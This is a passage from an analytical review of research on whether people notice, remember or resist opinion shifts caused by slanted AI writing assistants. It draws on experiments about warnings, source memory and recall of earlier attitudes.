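The two groups started with different opinions, since users who disagreed with the assistant in 2023 were three times as likely to call it unbalanced. Opponents have more room than supporters to move toward the assistant's position, but they may also have firmer reasons not to. Either would make the two groups' opinions shift by different amounts, even if noticing had no effect.

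Being persuaded can also cause people to miss the slant, rather than the reverse. Suppose the suggestions persuade Ruth that the tests are useful. When the survey then asks whether the suggestions were balanced, she judges them from her new position, and they seem like common sense. A neighbour who began with the same opinion but was not persuaded finds them one-sided. The comparison would show a larger shift among people who missed the slant, which could be mistaken for evidence that influence is stronger when it goes unnoticed.

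To avoid this, a researcher has to find out who tends to miss a slant before anyone uses the assistant on the issue under study. Participants could first write about something unrelated, such as school uniforms, with a slanted tool, and then identify the side it favoured. Two weeks later, a coin toss would give half of them a slanted assistant for an essay on standardised tests, while the other half wrote alone. The coin toss would also make the two groups comparable among people who missed the first slant, so a difference in opinion between them would indicate a shift in people who are poor at noticing. However, some of these people may notice the second slant, and the first exercise may put everyone on guard.

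Another approach is to make the slant very hard to detect. The researcher would weaken it until a separate group of people can't identify the favoured side more often than chance, even though they know to look for a slant and earn a bonus for correct answers. If that assistant still shifted the average opinion of its users, the opinions of people who had not noticed the slant must have shifted. The effect would be small, so the experiment would have to be very large.

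### Feeling influenced and being influenced

The clearest comparison of how much people felt influenced with how much they were measurably influenced comes from a task that didn't involve opinions. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people watched arrays of moving dots and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 rounds each. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors in both directions.

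In each round, people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it. Their average overestimate still rose from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points with the biased algorithm, while the accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Glickman and Sharot compared these two effects on a common scale in two ways and found them equal in size both times. Yet participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one (d = 0.57). They rated the biased algorithm about as influential as the random one.

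This result shows that the influence people feel can differ from the influence measured in them. It does not show that participants believed the biased algorithm had no effect on them, because it concerns the difference between two ratings. They may also have taken "influenced" to mean how much they had chosen to rely on each algorithm. People can observe their decision to trust a tool, but a two-point drift in their own estimates is hard for them to notice.

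Glickman and Sharot also write that being unaware of the influence makes people more susceptible to it. The comparison of ratings can't establish that, because the experimenters did not vary how aware people were.

Self-reports were more accurate in a different task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played clinicians who classified tissue samples from patients with an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the correct label depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI recommended a label for each sample. It was right about most samples but always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. Participants who copied this error more often also reported following the AI's advice more, with a correlation of 0.58 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second.

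The difference makes sense if people are reporting what they could observe. A label above a picture is a separate piece of advice, and the user knows whether she followed it. An autocomplete suggestion is more like the dots, because it may shift an opinion gradually, over many small exposures, without the user ever making a decision. Even for the labels, a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two-thirds of the variation between people unexplained, so the answers would be a poor guide to how much the AI influenced any one person.

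### Asking how people would otherwise have answered

Surveys often ask people directly whether something made them more or less favourable to a policy. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, call this the change format and show that it measures change badly. Many people report their current attitude instead of how it changed, which Graham and Coppock call response substitution.

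Coppock gives an example in a note titled *counterfactual format*. After American regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, a poll asked whether the news had made people more or less confident in vaccines. Respondents who had been confident all along wanted to say they still were, and the closest available answer was "more confident".

In a study of AI assistants, this error could produce an entirely false result. A study might include 100 firm supporters and 100 firm opponents of standardised tests, none of whom change their minds after using a chatbot. If the researcher asks whether the chatbot made them more or less favourable to the tests, many supporters will answer "more" and many opponents "less". The chatbot would appear to have pushed the two sides apart, as researchers expect a sycophantic chatbot to do.

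Graham and Coppock propose a different way of asking, which they call the counterfactual format. People state their present attitude, then say what it would have been if they had not known the information. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first. Because each answer reports an attitude rather than a change in it, someone who wants to express support can do so without claiming to have changed.

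Graham and Coppock compared the change format with the counterfactual format in a series of experiments. They used random assignment to estimate independently how much the information changed attitudes, and their *Supplementary materials for Asking About Attitude Change* (2020) compares this estimate with the effects that people reported. The change format got the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the counterfactual format did. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects a mislabelled appendix table, a sentence that misdescribes the estimates and two misstated numbers, none of which alters this conclusion.

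SurveyMonkey's *how to ask about attitude change* reports a commercial test of the same idea, using a question about how a new variant had affected people's concern about COVID. In the change format, 39% said they had become more concerned and 16% less. In the counterfactual format, the figures were 17% and 8%. The company considers the smaller figures more accurate. They may well be, given the earlier experiments, but the percentages come without an independent measure of how much people's concern had changed.

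For a slanted assistant, the corresponding question is "What would you have answered if you had written this page without the tool?" This is the best of the direct questions, because a shift is defined relative to that answer. But this type of question was designed for specific information that people know they have received, such as a scandal or a news report. Ruth can imagine not having heard about a scandal, but she can't imagine the page she would have written alone unless she knows which of her thoughts came from the suggestions. If she hasn't noticed any change, she will probably give the same answer twice, which makes her self-reported shift zero.

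An experiment can show how large this error is on average. In the earlier example, the assisted group averaged 3.5 and the control group 3.2, a shift of 0.3. If the assisted writers say they would have averaged 3.4 without the tool, they are reporting a shift of only 0.1. The researcher then knows that people understate the influence by 0.2 points on average, but not which people do so. Without a control group, the researcher could have mistaken the reported 0.1 for the actual shift.

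### Whether a warning protects

If people could resist a slant once they knew about it, telling them would be a simple remedy. Researchers could also test whether awareness matters by choosing at random whom to tell. The second of the 2026 co-writing experiments did this. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant might be biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards, in a debriefing. According to Dolan, neither message reduced the shift in attitudes, which surprised the researchers because similar messages had helped people resist misinformation.

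The messages were weak. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, a post on a design blog, quotes the researchers as saying that they modelled the messages on the brief, general notices in real products, such as the line under ChatGPT's text box about checking important information. The result is therefore useful to anyone who hopes that such notices are enough, but less informative about what would happen if users really understood the slant.

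The experiment may also have been too small to detect modest protection. If its 1,097 participants were split evenly between writing alone, using the assistant without a message, getting a warning and getting a debriefing, each group had about 274 people. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 0.085 standard deviations. If the assistant shifted attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations and the warning removed 28% of that (0.11), a comparison of the final answers would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. Accounting for the recorded baselines improves these odds, by an amount that depends on how stable people's answers were.

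The 28% figure comes from a study in which a warning did make the AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), GPT-4.1 tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception they held. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by only 0.86 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, alongside a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The warning reduced the effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%.

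The true proportion may be higher. Everyone in the study was selected for holding a misconception, and some would have expressed it less strongly the second time even without a conversation. That part of the 1.20 points isn't persuasion, so a warning can't reduce it.

The warned participants also rated the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31), so their reports changed in the same direction as their attitudes. This is slight evidence that self-reports track influence, but a warning may also make people reluctant to admit that a hostile source persuaded them. The transcripts offer better evidence of resistance, since people wrote and argued more after the strongest warning.

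Vicente and Matute found that warnings also reduced errors on their tissue samples. In their first experiment, 175 students classified samples with the AI's advice on the screen. Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the critical samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the percentages with a general statement that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. This reduced the error rate from about 30% to 17%. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning still made fewer errors, at about 14% against 28%.

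The warnings gave only limited protection. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI from the start, and people who were warned about the AI still made more errors than that group. In the first two experiments, warnings made no significant difference to how people classified ambiguous samples, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells, once the AI was no longer available. These samples are the closest thing in the study to a contested opinion, since neither answer is correct.

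| Study | Task | Content of the warning | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second co-writing experiment of 2026 | Writing about a contested issue | Brief and general | Before writing, or just after | No significant reduction in the shift |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Discussing an economic misconception | The chatbot is biased against your party | Before the conversation | 28% less persuasion |
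| Vicente and Matute | Classifying samples by colour | An error rate, or a general statement | Before the task | Fewer copied errors, but no significant effect on ambiguous samples |

Timing does not explain why the results differ, because all three studies included a single warning at the beginning. Vagueness alone does not explain it either, since a general statement was enough in the classification task, but it may matter in other tasks. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, a detailed warning reduced people's reliance on retracted information, while a general reminder that facts often go unchecked had less effect.

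A more likely explanation is that users differed in how well they could act on the warning. Someone who doubts a label on a tissue sample can check it against the colours. Checking an argument for standardised tests helps less, because the argument may be true. The slant lies in which arguments the assistant selects, and users cannot tell from any single suggestion what it left out. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were somewhere in between, since they could not easily check the economics but knew which way the chatbot was supposed to lean and could argue back.

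People can also know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch them. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, against a true rate of 17%), but they copied its errors most often. In the second experiment, 82% of the people without a warning said they had detected errors, compared with 93% of those with one, so most people in both groups knew that the AI made mistakes.

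Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 co-writing study, wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. A label such as "four of the last five suggestions favoured the tests" would give writers useful information by showing how one-sided the selection is. But a stronger warning may not produce more resistance. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, describe how people who expect a highly persuasive message sometimes move toward it in advance, which spares them the embarrassment of giving in later. A trial of such labels would have to measure both the shift in opinion and whether the labels led more users to notice the slant. If more users noticed it but their opinions shifted just as much, that would be good evidence that awareness of a slant does not protect people from it.

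## How an assistant's ideas come to feel like the writer's own

Warning writers about a slanted assistant's ideas may fail because, by the time they finish writing, they may no longer think of those ideas as the assistant's. Interviews, keystroke logs and memory tests all suggest that people lose track of which ideas came from the assistant. They provide less evidence about whether losing track is what changes people's opinions.

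### From reading a suggestion to owning it

*Reactive Writers*, whose authors include Jakesch and Bhat, describes interviews with 19 people from the United States and Britain. Each wrote about the effect of social media on society, using an autocomplete tool whose suggestions either praised or criticised social media. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the session on screen, including every suggestion, and paused it to ask what the writer had been thinking at that moment.

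The researchers sort the writers' accounts into three stages, the first of which they call "attention capture". A suggestion appears when a writer stops typing, often to work out what to say next. One writer described the result: "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This writer began typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

In the next step, "agreement-governed inclusion", the writer asks herself whether she agrees with the suggestion, which takes less effort than deciding what she thinks. Many writers had a low standard for agreement. One accepted sentences because nothing in them contradicted the writer's plan. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". After a few good suggestions, some people started pressing the tab key without reading the suggestion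 to the end.

In the last stage, "post-hoc personalisation", writers make the accepted text their own by shortening it, swapping in words they normally use or adding an example. One person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then felt a need to explain why they had said it and wrote about their own experience. Ruth might accept a suggestion that tests identify able pupils whom teachers overlook, then add a line about her son. Because she wrote that line herself, she could easily forget that the point it illustrates came from the tool.

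Writers who reject a suggestion can still end up writing about its subject. Two writers disliked the assistant's suggestions so much that they argued against them, and so wrote about topics it had raised. Three of the 19 found the tool constantly intrusive and never came to trust it. The researchers acknowledge that these reactions may be less common with a tool that is less slanted or interrupts less often.

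### What the keystroke logs add

The researchers looked for the same pattern in the logs that Jakesch and colleagues published from the 2023 experiment. They kept 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions after removing faulty recordings and outliers. The sessions come from the same people whose opinions had shifted in that experiment, so the analysis helps explain the earlier result but is not independent evidence for it.

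On average, assisted writers took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group (roughly 249 seconds against 269). Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, whereas the researchers calculated that the control group's natural pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds. The assisted writers therefore paused for about 40 seconds longer, presumably to read the suggestions.

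To trace ideas, the researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as mental health, privacy, and addiction and distraction. They then compared each topic's share of the suggestions with its share of the essays, separately for the two assistants. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. Across all topics, each additional percentage point in a topic's share of the suggestions was associated with an additional 0.64 points in its share of the essays. When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the figure was 0.24 points.

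A similar link appeared for individual writers. For each suggestion a writer saw on a topic, their essay had about 4.4 more words on that topic, and they typed about two more words on it themselves. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has begun. Someone already typing about teenagers who are always on their phones will receive suggestions about addiction, and would have written about addiction anyway. The researchers acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". Random assignment gives firmer evidence that the assistant changed what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more than the control group about addiction, bullying and loneliness,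 and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. But that comparison covers the whole essay, including the suggestions people accepted. Measuring how far the assistant influenced people's own sentences would require comparing the randomly assigned groups on self-typed words alone.

### Feeling in control

The interviewees mostly said they felt in control, since they could reject any suggestion, or accept it and change it later. When an interviewer directly asked one of them whether the assistant had influenced the essay, the interviewee said no, because they had chosen not to use some of its suggestions.

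Two people said something different while going through the replay. One remarked, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", but did not mind because they could always take it back. The other, who had planned to write about benefits, acknowledged that the suggestions had been about fake news, mental health and harassment, which they had not planned to cover.

The replay seems to have shown these writers a deviation that they had missed. But nobody asked them about it before the replay, so they may have known all along. The interview guide also included a question about whether a suggestion had inspired the sentence after it, which could have led people to say yes. Such an admission would also fail Nisbett and Wilson's test, because an outsider watching the same recording could have spotted the same deviation. A replay is still useful for measuring influence, since it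 gives the writer a record to consult instead of her memory. In this study, it recorded how the text had changed, and the researchers did not measure whether the interviewees' opinions had changed with it.

### Why the opinion moves as well as the page

People can write a one-sided page without changing their minds, as debaters and lawyers do. The researchers suggest that co-writers persuade themselves, because people tend to be influenced more by arguments they produce or elaborate than by arguments they only hear. Self-persuasion could work in several ways. A simpler possibility is that the suggestions contain good arguments the writer had not met before.

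Self-perception is one form of self-persuasion. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Ruth reads over her page, sees that it favours the tests, and concludes that she must favour them.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains the same change differently. People feel uncomfortable when they have done something that conflicts with their beliefs, and they may adjust the belief to relieve the discomfort. On this account, Ruth changes her mind because she has put her name to a page that takes a stronger position than she would.

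In biased scanning, an idea associated with Irving Janis, someone preparing to argue for one side searches her memory for reasons that support it. When she then gives her opinion in a survey, those reasons come to mind more easily than the reasons against, even if she already knew the reasons on both sides. This process involves neither inference nor discomfort.

The four explanations make different predictions about cases that the earlier experiments touched on.

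| Explanation | People who accept no text | A static list of the same arguments | Writers who notice the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Shift if they read the suggestions | Works as well, if people read it as closely | Shift about as much, unless they distrust the arguments |
| Self-perception | Shift only if the suggestions changed what they wrote | Works only by changing what people write | Shift less, if they put the page's slant down to the tool |
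| Cognitive dissonance | Do not shift, unless they wrote something they disbelieved | Works only if people then write something they disbelieve | Shift less, because they can blame the tool |
| Biased scanning | Shift, unless they look for rebuttals | Works less well, because it does not redirect each pause | Shift about as much, unless they look for the other side's reasons |

In the 2026 experiments, people who accepted no text still appeared to shift their opinions, a static list moved opinions less than autocomplete did, and a warning made no significant difference. Exposure to new arguments could explain the first and third results, and also the second if people skimmed the list. But many of the arguments about whether social media is good for society can't have been new, because the subject is so familiar, although one interviewee said they would never have thought of misinformation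 or hate speech on their own.

Cognitive dissonance is the explanation that fits the interviews least well. The interviewees mostly accepted text they agreed with, and the one who noticed a deviation from their original stance was comfortable with it. A defender of the theory could reply that people feel comfortable once their belief has changed, and that dissonance should be strongest in people who feel they chose freely, as these writers did.

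Self-perception can explain why opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions, provided that the suggestions influenced what they typed, as the topic analysis suggests. The warning's small effect is harder to explain this way, though a brief notice that an assistant may be biased might not lead people to attribute their own writing to it, in which case the theory predicts little change.

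Biased scanning fits all three results most easily, partly because it is hard to disprove. One can usually suppose that people thought of whatever reasons would produce the result. The existing results don't rule out any of the four explanations, and several could operate in the same person.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher would first record people's opinions of standardised tests, and a few weeks later assign them at random to four groups. The first group writes about the tests without assistance, and the second writes about them with an ordinary slanted autocomplete tool. The third group types out a text on an unrelated subject while arguments for the tests appear on the screen at the pace of real suggestions, so they see the arguments without writing about them. The fourth group writes about the tests with suggestions that contain no arguments, only openings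 such as "One good thing about the tests is", which people must finish from what they already know.

If new arguments cause the shift, the third group's opinions should move and the fourth group's should not. The other three explanations predict the reverse. To distinguish self-perception from biased scanning, the researcher could tell half of the fourth group, after they have written but before the survey, that the program chose at random which side its openings would favour. The shift should then shrink if self-perception causes it, because people would have less reason to treat what they wrote as evidence of what they believe. Biased scanning predicts that the shift would stay the same, since the reasons are still fresh in mind. The message might also make people correct their answers on purpose, and giving it to half of the third group would show how much they do so.

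The recorded baselines help test the dissonance explanation. Dissonance predicts a shift mainly in people who initially opposed the tests and wrote in favour of them, whereas self-perception should matter most for people who had no firm opinion to start with.

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a shift of 0.2 standard deviations from one of 0.1, such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group or half-group being compared. Using the recorded baselines in the analysis would reduce this number.

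### Remembering whose idea it was

A writer can attribute a change of opinion to the assistant only if she remembers which ideas came from it. Psychologists call this kind of judgment source monitoring, and the standard account is a 1993 paper by Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay. As *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory, memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from features of the memory, such as what they saw or heard, when and where it happened, how they felt, and whether they remember the mental effort of producing the idea. If these features aren't enough, people rely on cruder cues, such as how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

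If a neighbour tells Ruth that the tests are fairer than teachers' grades, she may later recall his voice and his kitchen. A suggestion from her autocomplete tool gives her far fewer details to remember its source by, because it appears in the middle of her own sentence, on the same screen and in the same few minutes as the rest of her text. If she then rewords it and adds an example, she will also remember working on it, which is normally good evidence that an idea is one's own.

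Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember which parts of their work came from AI. Their 184 participants each proposed 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of each task alone and had to copy the other half from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether AI had helped with the idea and whether it had helped with the sentence.

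| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row is closest to reactive writing because the AI supplied the idea and the person put it into words. People were right only 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. They were fairly confident in these answers, at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and no more confident when right than when wrong.

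The pattern suggests that many people inferred who had come up with an idea from who had written the sentence. Someone who always named the same source for both would be right about the idea when she had produced both or neither, and wrong when she had produced only one. If people did this, the 92.4% also overstates how well they remembered their own ideas. Either way, putting an idea into one's own words seems to make it harder to recall where it came from.

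The study differs from opinionated co-writing. The researchers chose problems that were not very controversial, and the chatbot sat in a panel beside the text, which probably made its contributions easier to remember than suggestions at the cursor. Participants also had a week to forget which ideas came from the chatbot. The co-writing experiments measured opinions in the same session, so this kind of forgetting can't have caused the shifts in those experiments. It could make a shift harder to undo, though, because Ruth has no reason to discount an argument she believes she thought of herself.

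People may also sign a text that they know is not theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce postcards from New York and upload them to a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone. For the others, they edited a text by GPT-3, chose one of three such texts, or received one without any choice or editing. Most felt that the AI's postcards belonged to the AI. Yet for each type of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. A second study, with 96 people, found the same discrepancy.

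Disclosure is therefore an unreliable measure of what a user remembers about an assistant's contribution. Some of Draxler and colleagues' participants regarded the AI as just a tool, and others worried that the recipient would think they hadn't bothered to write. Those who felt more in control of the content also had a stronger sense of ownership. Participants in the study could change at most 30 words of an AI postcard, so people who can reject or rewrite every line, as in co-writing, will probably feel more strongly that the text is theirs.

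### Preferring the assistant's version

Participants in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* had just written down their own views when they saw the AI's version, so they did not have to rely on memory. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph based on the person's rating, reasons or paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own.

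People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases this was at least partly because it reflected their opinion better. Separate readers, who did not know how the paragraphs were produced, rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, when they read the AI-assisted versions.

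Most of the writers objected to this kind of change in principle. When asked whether they would be okay with AI making their political opinions seem more extreme, they gave an average answer of 35, where 50 meant ambivalent. Their average answer was 81 for AI making their writing clearer.

A follow-up study with 669 new writers tested whether people accepted the AI's paragraphs because they didn't know about its effects. Before editing and again before choosing a version, some had to acknowledge a notice saying that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. They edited no more often, and their preference for the AI's version did not change significantly. Each version of the notice went to between 154 and 185 people, so the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

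The researchers conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. They suggest instead that people accept some distortion to get a better text, and a later experiment supports this. When the researchers selected AI paragraphs closer to the writer's apparent stance, the exaggeration fell by about half, but people preferred the AI's version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the selection. These paragraphs also made the writers seem less confident and less clear.

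However, the notice told people only what AI tends to do, not that their own paragraph had become more extreme. Reading a stronger version of their opinion may also have made some people hold it more strongly, in which case the paragraph did reflect what they thought by the time they approved it. The researchers could have tested this by asking people to rate the proposals again after editing, and comparing their ratings with those of people who had seen only their own paragraphs.

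## Asking people what they used to think

The people who edited AI-written political paragraphs had stated their own views moments earlier. Researchers often have no such record, either because they arrive after people have started using an assistant or because they worry that asking beforehand will influence the result. They can instead ask people what they used to think and compare that with what they think now. This comparison can miss a real change or show a false one, because people partly infer their earlier opinion from their present one.

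### Recalling the new opinion as the old one

In 1970 Daryl Bem, who proposed self-perception theory, and Keith McConnell tested whether people notice when writing an essay changes their minds. As Nisbett and Wilson describe the experiment, students stated an attitude and later wrote an essay against it. People who feel they freely chose to write such an essay tend to move toward its conclusion, and these students did. Bem and McConnell then asked them what their attitude had been when they first stated it, a week earlier. A control group answered accurately, but the essay writers said they had held their new attitude then too.

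These students could report their new attitude but not that it was new. An ordinary survey after an AI session has the same limitation, because a truthful answer about what someone thinks today doesn't show whether she thought it yesterday.

In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman found larger errors. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children between districts to racially integrate schools. One or two weeks later, they invited the students to discuss busing in groups. Each group contained three students who had taken the same side and a fourth who secretly worked for the researchers. The fourth student had prepared persuasive arguments and kept arguing against the other three.

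The planted student made opponents of busing much less opposed and turned most of its supporters against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original opinion as accurately as they could, and reminded them that the researchers still had the first questionnaire and would check. On average, the former supporters recalled having been against busing, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled having been.

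The students had been warned that their answers would be checked, so they had a reason to get them right, and they still got them wrong. This makes it less likely that they were lying to seem consistent. In the conversation afterwards, no student said that the discussion had changed their position, and most said that it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already believed. These comments are weaker evidence, because few teenagers would want to admit that a planted classmate had persuaded them.

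In this experiment too, a control group recalled its opinions accurately. The control groups show that the passing of a week or two did not by itself cause the errors, but they don't show how well people remember their opinions. Someone who has not changed her mind can give the right answer by repeating her present opinion, without remembering her earlier one. To test memory, researchers have to look at people whose opinions have changed.

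### How much of a change people remember

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked psychology students at the start of a semester to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. They chose the topic because students know little of the research on it and few have children, which should make their beliefs easier to change.

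Between six and eleven weeks later, the students read a text of about 1,900 words that used scientific studies to argue one side. For a random half of the students, the text supported their belief, and for the other half it contradicted it. After some memory tests, they rated their belief again on a separate sheet of paper. The experimenter took this sheet away and handed them another, on which they were to circle the number they had chosen at the beginning of the semester. Wolfe and Williams ran the experiment twice, with 128 students and then with 117.

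The table puts believers and disbelievers on the same scale, where 1 is the firmest version of a student's original belief and higher numbers are closer to the opposite belief.

| Experiment and text | Recorded at the start | After reading | Recalled | Actual change | Remembered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, contradicting text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| First, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
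| Second, contradicting text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Second, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read a text contradicting their beliefs remembered about a quarter of the change in those beliefs. Understanding the text better did not seem to help. How accurately students recalled their earlier belief was not significantly related to how well they recognised the text's sentences, answered questions about it or listed its evidence, although the samples may have been too small to detect a weak relationship.

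The group averages are more reliable than some of the significance tests. In the second experiment, the article gives an overall recalled average of 3.30, which is impossible if the two groups averaged 2.75 and 3.48 and were about equally large. The figure and its test result are identical to those for the belief after reading, so they look like a copying error. Wolfe and Williams also report that belief change explains nearly all of the text's effect on recall errors. However, they calculated both measures by subtracting from the same initial rating, and two numbers that share a component will be related even if memory is not involved.

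Students rated their current belief before they recalled the old one, so they could have adjusted their recollection to fit the current rating. Wolfe and Williams reversed the order in a later study and found that it affected neither answer.

The same error occurs outside the laboratory, without a planted student or one-sided text, and over much longer periods. Gregory Markus's 1986 study of political attitudes used panel data, from repeated interviews with the same people over years, so he could compare what people said they used to think with what they had said at the time. Wolfe and Williams count it among the studies in which people recalled their earlier attitudes as closer to their current ones than they had been.

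### A simple model of the error

These results suggest treating a recalled opinion as a mixture of the present opinion and the original one:

recalled = w × current + (1 − w) × original

The weight w runs from 0, for perfect memory, to 1, for someone who repeats her present opinion. Suppose Ruth, the parent who wrote about standardised tests, has a w of 0.8. Her opinion was 3.0 in the morning and is now 3.5, so she recalls the morning's opinion as 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.4. Her opinion has risen by 0.5 points, but she remembers a rise of 0.1.

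Under this model, the remembered change is (1 − w) times the real one. The model can also produce the reversal among Goethals and Reckman's students. If supporters of busing went from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale, opponents went from 2 to 3, and w is 0.8, the supporters will recall having been at 2.4 and the opponents at 2.8. The original supporters will then remember having been more opposed to busing than the original opponents will.

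A study that relies on remembered change therefore needs far more participants. If people remember a fifth of the shift and their answers vary as much as before, detecting it takes 25 times as many people, because the number needed rises with the square of the fivefold reduction.

For the students who read a contradicting text, w comes to about 0.75 in both of Wolfe and Williams's experiments. In the first, students misremembered their original answer by 1.35 points (3.58 − 2.23), out of a real change of 1.79. But part of this error has nothing to do with persuasion. Only students with extreme answers could take part, and some had answered more extremely than they usually would. Such people tend to give a more moderate answer the next time, and a more moderate guess about their earlier answer, whatever they read in between. That would explain why even students who read a supporting text appeared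 to soften.

Subtracting the results for the supporting text removes most of this problem, because the students were randomly assigned to the texts. In the first experiment, the contradicting text added 1.37 points of real change and 0.93 points of recall error, a ratio of 0.68. In the second, it added 1.42 and 0.88, a ratio of 0.62. So 0.6 to 0.7 is probably a better estimate of w for these students than 0.75.

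Such an estimate of w can't reliably correct people's answers, because small errors in w produce large errors in the result. If Ruth remembers a change of 0.1 and her w is 0.8, dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives the true change of 0.5. But the same answer would imply a change of 0.33 if her w were 0.7, and a full point if it were 0.9. Finding Ruth's own w would require a record of what she used to think, which would make the correction unnecessary.

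A value of w measured in one setting also may not hold in another. Wolfe and Williams's students had weeks to forget an answer on a topic most of them had little reason to care about. Ruth answered her questions the same morning, on a matter her council was debating, and may remember which numbers she circled. These experiments also used essays, discussions and texts rather than AI assistants, so they give a reason to distrust people's recall after using an assistant but don't measure how wrong it will be.

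### Why people misremember

The psychologist Michael Ross explained such errors in 1989 by proposing that people reconstruct their past attitudes in two steps. They start with their present attitude, which they can easily identify. They then consider, usually without putting it into words, whether they are likely to have felt differently at the time, and adjust accordingly. The adjustment depends on what Ross called an implicit theory, a person's general idea of which personal characteristics stay the same and what causes characteristics to change.

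Most people assume that their opinions on social questions are fairly stable. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes in a discussion, or in front of a text box, sees no reason to think she has changed, so when asked what she used to think, she gives an answer close to her current opinion. This shortcut works if her opinion has stayed the same, but it fails for people whose opinions have moved, who are the people a study of influence is looking for.

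Wolfe and Williams suggest another explanation, which doesn't require people to have a theory about themselves. When people try to reconstruct what they believed before reading a text, the text's content comes to mind because they have just read it. Their earlier belief is harder to remember, because it may have rested on a vague feeling or a childhood memory. Some students may have had no belief about spanking until the questionnaire asked for one, and so had little to remember beyond a number on a screen.

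The two explanations can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people assume their opinions are more stable than they are, telling them that opinions on this issue often change should make them look harder for a difference. If the arguments they have just read make it hard to recall what they thought before, it would help more to let an hour pass or to show them something from the earlier occasion, such as a message Ruth sent a friend about the tests last month. An experiment could compare the two remedies among people whose earlier answers are on file. However, reminding people that opinions change may lead them to report changes that never happened.

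### Remembering a change that did not happen

Ross's account predicts this opposite error in anyone who expects to have changed. He and Michael Conway demonstrated it in 1984 with a study skills course. Students who wanted to take the course first rated their own skills. The researchers then randomly assigned them to the course or a waiting list, and later asked both groups to recall their first ratings.

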